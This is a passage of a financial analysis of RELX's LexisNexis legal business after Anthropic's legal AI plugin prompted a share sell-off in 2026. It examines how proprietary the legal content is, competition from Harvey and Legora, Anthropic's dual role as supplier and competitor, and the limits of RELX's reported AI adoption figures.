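RELX's shares fell 371p the next day to close at 2,214p, a drop of 14%. Thomson Reuters fell 16% and Wolters Kluwer 13%. RELX's fall was too large to reflect fears about LexisNexis alone, unless investors valued its profits much more highly than the rest of the group's. Legal earned about 12% of RELX's adjusted operating profit in the first half of 2026, so writing it off completely would have taken roughly 12% off the shares. The London Stock Exchange Group, which sells financial data, also fell 13% that day, and the advertising company WPP fell 8.7%. Indyk and Masoni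 report in *AI concerns pummel European software stocks* that traders and analysts described the plugin as only one of the catalysts for a sell-off that was already under way.

Most of the decline in RELX's shares came before the plugin. The shares peaked at almost 4,200p in spring 2025 and had fallen 38% by 2 February, according to *Stockwatch* (Jackson, 2026). In January, ING analysts noted that investors were worried about RELX's ability to compete with legal AI start-ups, according to *RELX, Wolters Kluwer Shares Plunge on AI Competition Fears* (Stonor, 2026).

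The recovery was uneven. RELX regularly buys back its own shares and publishes the prices it pays. In the week to 1 May, its daily average price was between 2,645p and 2,698p a share, according to RELX's *Transaction in Own Shares* (2026), slightly more than the 2,585p at which the shares had closed before the fall. On 23 July, when Engstrom gave the 90% figure, the shares rose 2.6% but were still 35% lower than a year earlier, according to Sandle in *RELX's growth accelerates in scientific and legal units*. Three weeks later RELX was paying about 2,573p. Investors evidently did not think the July results had settled whether AI would displace LexisNexis.

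The shares then rose, and on 2 December RELX bought some back at an average of 3,095p, 20% above the price before the plugin's release but still about a quarter below the 2025 peak. RELX's total market value had risen by less, about 14%, because the company had bought back almost 5% of its shares during the year. In October a Morningstar analyst still considered the shares "deeply undervalued" (*RELX PLC ADR Analysis*).

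### Which legal work needs LexisNexis's content

RELX held its annual results call nine days after the fall, and the first question was about it. Engstrom and Luff argued that legal work depends on current, verified content and that LexisNexis's collection would be very hard to copy. They said other AI tools could not offer the same value without that content. They also expected companies that make workflow tools to complement LexisNexis rather than replace it.

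Luff limited the first claim to work that "relies on content", above all legal research, according to RELX's transcript. In September 2025, in a conversation RELX published, Walsh had given the example of a lawyer looking for a precedent in a securities case. He said the text of the case alone would probably be useless, because the lawyer also needs to know whether the decision is still valid, which statutes apply, how legislators arrived at them and how experts interpret them.

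But many legal tasks need little or none of this. To review a non-disclosure agreement, a company's lawyer mostly needs the agreement and the company's rules about what it will accept. Anthropic's plugin was for this kind of work. Walsh acknowledged that, so far, companies were using generative AI mostly for simple tasks such as drafting an email or summarising a document. He also said that 30% to 40% of a typical firm's legal work was purely administrative.

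Walsh replied that AI tools would move on to longer tasks, whose quality would increasingly depend on accurate content. This is plausible for litigation, where citing one overruled case can ruin an argument. It is less convincing for routine contracts, which may need no outside legal source however many steps the software carries out. RELX's argument is therefore stronger for the research subscription than for the drafting and document tools LexisNexis has added to it.

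### How much of the collection a rival could copy

Ciaran Donnelly, an analyst at Citi, asked on the February call how much of the legal content was public rather than proprietary. Engstrom listed several kinds of content but gave no proportions. Much of the basic material is public. In the United States, nobody holds copyright in court opinions or statutes, so competitors are free to copy any they can collect.

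The difficulty of copying varies a great deal across the collection.

| Part of the collection | Source | What a rival would need |
|---|---|---|
| Court decisions and statutes | Courts and legislatures | A way to collect and update them, and older records |
| Public records about people and companies | Mostly government agencies | Access, and controls that meet privacy law |
| News and trade publications | Outside publishers | Licences from those publishers |
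| Legal commentary and practical guidance | Lawyers who write for LexisNexis | Its own expert authors |
| Case summaries and Shepard's | LexisNexis editors and systems | New summaries and a new citation service |

Even the public part takes work to collect and keep current. Some court websites charge for access or block automated collection, and Walsh said a court may revise an opinion three or four times after publishing it. Some older records have disappeared from courthouses and archives, and AI can't recreate them, but Walsh said that in many cases LexisNexis has the only surviving copy.

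American privacy laws also restrict how companies collect and distribute records about people. Walsh said LexisNexis had spent decades building the systems needed to comply. A start-up could license much of the news, but it could not copy well-known legal works such as *Collier on Bankruptcy* without permission.

Walsh called all of LexisNexis's content proprietary because the company has enriched every part of it. The enriched version is proprietary, but a competitor doesn't need it if it can make its own version that is good enough. Daniel Kerven, the J.P. Morgan analyst, asked whether AI made this easier. Walsh replied that the value lay in the combination of documents, history and links, but did not say whether AI had reduced the cost of building a similar collection.

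AI has almost certainly made it easier to do work that once needed specialist software or editors. A language model can read documents in many formats, match different spellings of a name and draft a case summary.

RELX's proposed purchase of Doctrine also suggests that a newcomer can build a useful collection. In RELX's July transcript, Luff said Doctrine had spent about a decade building "a very valuable content set in France". But that is a long time to spend on one country when investors are worried about next year's models. If Doctrine is typical, a newcomer could become a serious local competitor or a company that RELX buys, but is unlikely to replace LexisNexis quickly.

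A citation service is harder to replace gradually. If a new service missed one in fifty overruled cases, lawyers would still have to check every answer elsewhere, and many would keep paying for Shepard's.

### Whether general models can manage without access

Donnelly also asked whether RELX would license its data for use in tools such as Claude Cowork. Engstrom said no, calling the content "the centrepiece of our strategy", but said RELX might license small amounts in non-core areas. Walsh said customer agreements prevent others from training AI models on the content.

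This protects LexisNexis only if lawyers can tell the difference. ChatGPT matched the specialist tools on accuracy in the Vals AI test, which LexisNexis did not take part in. In the March 2026 test of state laws, which are public, LexisNexis's tool trailed STARA even though LexisNexis owns a much larger collection.

RELX can reply that both tests were narrow, and that a lawyer who files a document in court needs sources as well as a correct answer. Its best evidence is that customers keep paying. But general models don't have to match LexisNexis on every question to reduce its income. If a firm used ChatGPT for first drafts and early research, it might still need the LexisNexis database to check the results, but it could refuse to pay extra for Protégé.

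LexisNexis seems to have recognised that lawyers also want information from outside its collection. When it added open-web research in August 2025, Walsh said customers would no longer have to combine its product with another search tool.

### Information-based tools and workflow tools

On the July call, Engstrom answered the fear of competition by separating legal information from legal technology software. He put the US legal information market, where he said LexisNexis operated, at about $5bn a year. He put legal technology software at about $25bn and said many people expected it to reach $75bn to $100bn within ten years. He did not say whether the software figure was also for the US alone, so the two may not be comparable.

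An information-based tool uses a legal database to answer questions. A workflow tool carries out or organises a firm's work, for example by moving a contract through its stages of approval, and may not need a database. Engstrom said RELX was "not attempting to or planning to" compete directly with workflow software companies. In February he had said that RELX had virtually no revenue from such software.

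Walsh had sounded much more ambitious ten months before the July call, when he said the legal business had moved from the information market into the broader legal services market, worth more than $400bn in the United States. He called this a "multi billion dollar expansion opportunity" and compared it to how the risk business had grown out of Legal.

Walsh's $400bn is roughly what clients pay for legal work, most of it to lawyers, while Engstrom's $25bn is what buyers spend on software. LexisNexis could help lawyers draft documents, and so earn a little of the $400bn, without selling a system to run a law firm. Engstrom allowed for this when he said RELX would offer "content related workflow tools".

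The two kinds of tool are still hard to tell apart in practice. On a call in February, Engstrom said Protégé had nearly 300 workflows and that LexisNexis could add two or three a day. Some of these workflows draft or review documents, as Harvey and Anthropic's plugin do. Luff said on the same call that RELX had "a strong offering to move into some of that market", meaning the wider market for legal technology.

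RELX can use this division of the market to make AI rivals look harmless, because their sales then belong to a market it has chosen not to enter. By the same argument, LexisNexis has limited room to grow. At July 2026 exchange rates, the Legal division's North American revenue is about $1.6bn, roughly a third of Engstrom's $5bn if nearly all of that revenue falls within his definition. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters' legal business are both growing at around 10%, so neither can be growing mainly by taking sales from the other. Either their customers are spending more on legal information, or the two companies are already receiving money that would once have gone to other software or services.

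### Harvey, Legora and Luminance

Harvey and Legora are start-ups that sell AI assistants to law firms and companies. On the July call, Will Packer of BNP Paribas said their combined annual recurring revenue was more than $400m, based on the start-ups' own announcements. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force at one moment, so it can be much higher than the revenue a fast-growing company has recorded.

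The $400m is about a sixth of the Legal division's 2025 revenue. It is 8% of Engstrom's information market but less than 2% of his software market, so the threat looks much smaller if Harvey and Legora count as software companies. Legal's 10% growth adds about $240m a year. If Harvey and Legora together are adding more than that, they are already growing faster than Legal in dollars as well as in percentage terms.

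Steve Liechti of Deutsche Numis had asked in February why a lawyer who already used Harvey or Legora would also buy Protégé as a workflow tool. Luff answered that it depended on the work, and that LexisNexis had the advantage wherever the task relied on current law. Engstrom said he saw the two start-ups "more as complements than competitors". He said large law firms already use more than a hundred pieces of software, so they would not have to drop one product to buy another.

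LexisNexis costs its customers less than 1% of their revenue, according to Walsh. A law firm could therefore afford both products if each saved enough time. But the firm's technology budget is much smaller than its revenue, and a manager who finds two assistants drafting similar letters may well cancel one. Henry Hayden of Rothschild & Co Redburn asked on the same call when firms would start buying fewer products. Luff expected them to keep experimenting and gave no date.

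LexisNexis has embedded Lexis+ AI in Harvey's product, and RELX owns part of Harvey through its venture capital arm. LexisNexis has a similar arrangement with Luminance. Walsh said LexisNexis had about 25 partnerships with other software companies.

This is consistent with Engstrom's refusal to license the database. Harvey's users get answers from LexisNexis's system, but Harvey does not get a copy of the documents. When Kerven asked how the companies shared the revenue, Walsh talked about the benefits for customers instead. The public descriptions of the Harvey and Luminance arrangements also leave out whether a user needs a separate LexisNexis subscription. If so, each new Harvey customer could help LexisNexis keep or win a subscriber. If Harvey instead pays a fee and includes the answers in its own price, some firms might eventually drop their direct subscriptions.

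Harvey could also become the place where lawyers begin their work, with LexisNexis as one of several sources behind it. Harvey would then have more influence over which source its users see and how much LexisNexis can charge. LexisNexis could respond by withdrawing its answers, a strong threat as long as Harvey had no equally good alternative. RELX's stake gives it a share of any success Harvey has, but an investment gain would not replace lost subscription revenue in the Legal division.

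### Anthropic as supplier and competitor

Anthropic supplied LexisNexis with models long before it released the legal plugin. Walsh said LexisNexis was among Anthropic's first business customers, and that Anthropic had trained its engineers to write instructions for the models. Engstrom described Anthropic and OpenAI as close partners.

On 24 February, three weeks after the share fall, LexisNexis announced that it had integrated Anthropic's legal plugin into Protégé, the Law Gazette reported. RELX's shares rose 5.5%. The integration brought Anthropic's tool into LexisNexis's platform without moving the LexisNexis database into Claude. This fits the strategy Engstrom had described on the February call, which was to embed the best new tools when they helped with content-related work and connect to other software when they did not.

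Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) argued that the plugin was a warning to companies whose products are little more than a wrapper around someone else's model, because their customers could save money by going directly to the AI company. Engstrom said the legal start-ups had named tools from the model makers as their biggest threat.

LexisNexis has the database, so it is more than a wrapper around an AI model. But competition from AI threatens the extra charge for its AI version more than the basic subscription. Suppose a firm pays £100,000 a year for the database and another £15,000 for the assistant. If Claude becomes good enough at drafting and summarising, the firm might keep the database and drop the assistant. LexisNexis would keep the customer but lose much of the growth it expects from AI.

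The renewal figures so far are evidence against this kind of unbundling. The AI platform's share of renewal value rose to about three quarters in the first half of 2026, and most of that half came after the plugin's release. The 90% share of new sales is also weak evidence against it, provided new customers could have bought a version without AI.

LexisNexis can also switch between models, which makes it harder for any one supplier to overcharge it. But that doesn't stop suppliers from selling directly to lawyers.

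### Why 90% fits both growth and decline

The table shows two hypothetical companies. Each starts the year with contracts worth £300m a year, of which £100m come up for renewal.

| | Growing company | Shrinking company |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts customers renew, at old prices | £95m | £80m |
| Price change at renewal | +10% | −5% |
| Renewal value | £104.5m | £76m |
| New sales | £15m | £10m |
| AI share of new sales | 90% | 90% |
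| AI share of renewal value | 75% | 75% |
| All contracts at year end | £319.5m | £286m |
| Change over the year | +6.5% | −4.7% |

Both companies could announce the same AI shares that Engstrom gave. They differ in how many customers leave, what the remaining customers pay and how much new business comes in.

Cancellations would show whether customers were leaving LexisNexis altogether. A record of where they went would help to distinguish firms that moved to Westlaw, which is ordinary competition, from firms that replaced their research service with Claude, which is what investors fear. Renewal prices would show whether LexisNexis was keeping customers only by discounting. Win rates, the share of contested sales that a company wins, would show whether new firms were choosing other products. RELX publishes none of these figures for Legal.

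The closest RELX comes to giving a renewal rate is Engstrom's statement in July that "strong renewals and strong new sales" had supported Legal's growth. RELX's *Trading Update* (2026), published in April, also reported strong new sales for the group after the plugin's release. These statements make a sharp deterioration unlikely, since listed companies have good reason not to mislead investors about their trading. But RELX has not defined "strong" for renewals, and might still use the word after losing a few more customers than usual.

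### What the October growth figure adds

The legal division's 10% growth over the first nine months of 2026 is the best evidence against immediate displacement. But Koopman noted in October that the longer-term threat from AI rivals had yet to be tested.

The October figure adds only three months to what RELX had already reported. The half-year and nine-month growth rates are both rounded, so if the three quarters were of equal size, third-quarter growth could have been anywhere from 7.5% to 12.5%.

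The three-year contracts also delay evidence of displacement. If renewals are spread evenly, only about 22% of subscriptions came up for renewal between the plugin's release and the end of September. If an extra tenth of those customers had left because of AI, LexisNexis would have lost about 2% of its subscription business by the end of September, but its growth over the nine months would have been less than one percentage point lower. Price rises or sales to other customers could easily have hidden that slowdown.

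Growth could stay high for some time even if new sales weakened, because most of the effect of 2025's strong sales is still to come. A firm that signed a three-year contract in January 2026, just before Anthropic released its plugin, may not have to decide whether to renew until January 2029.
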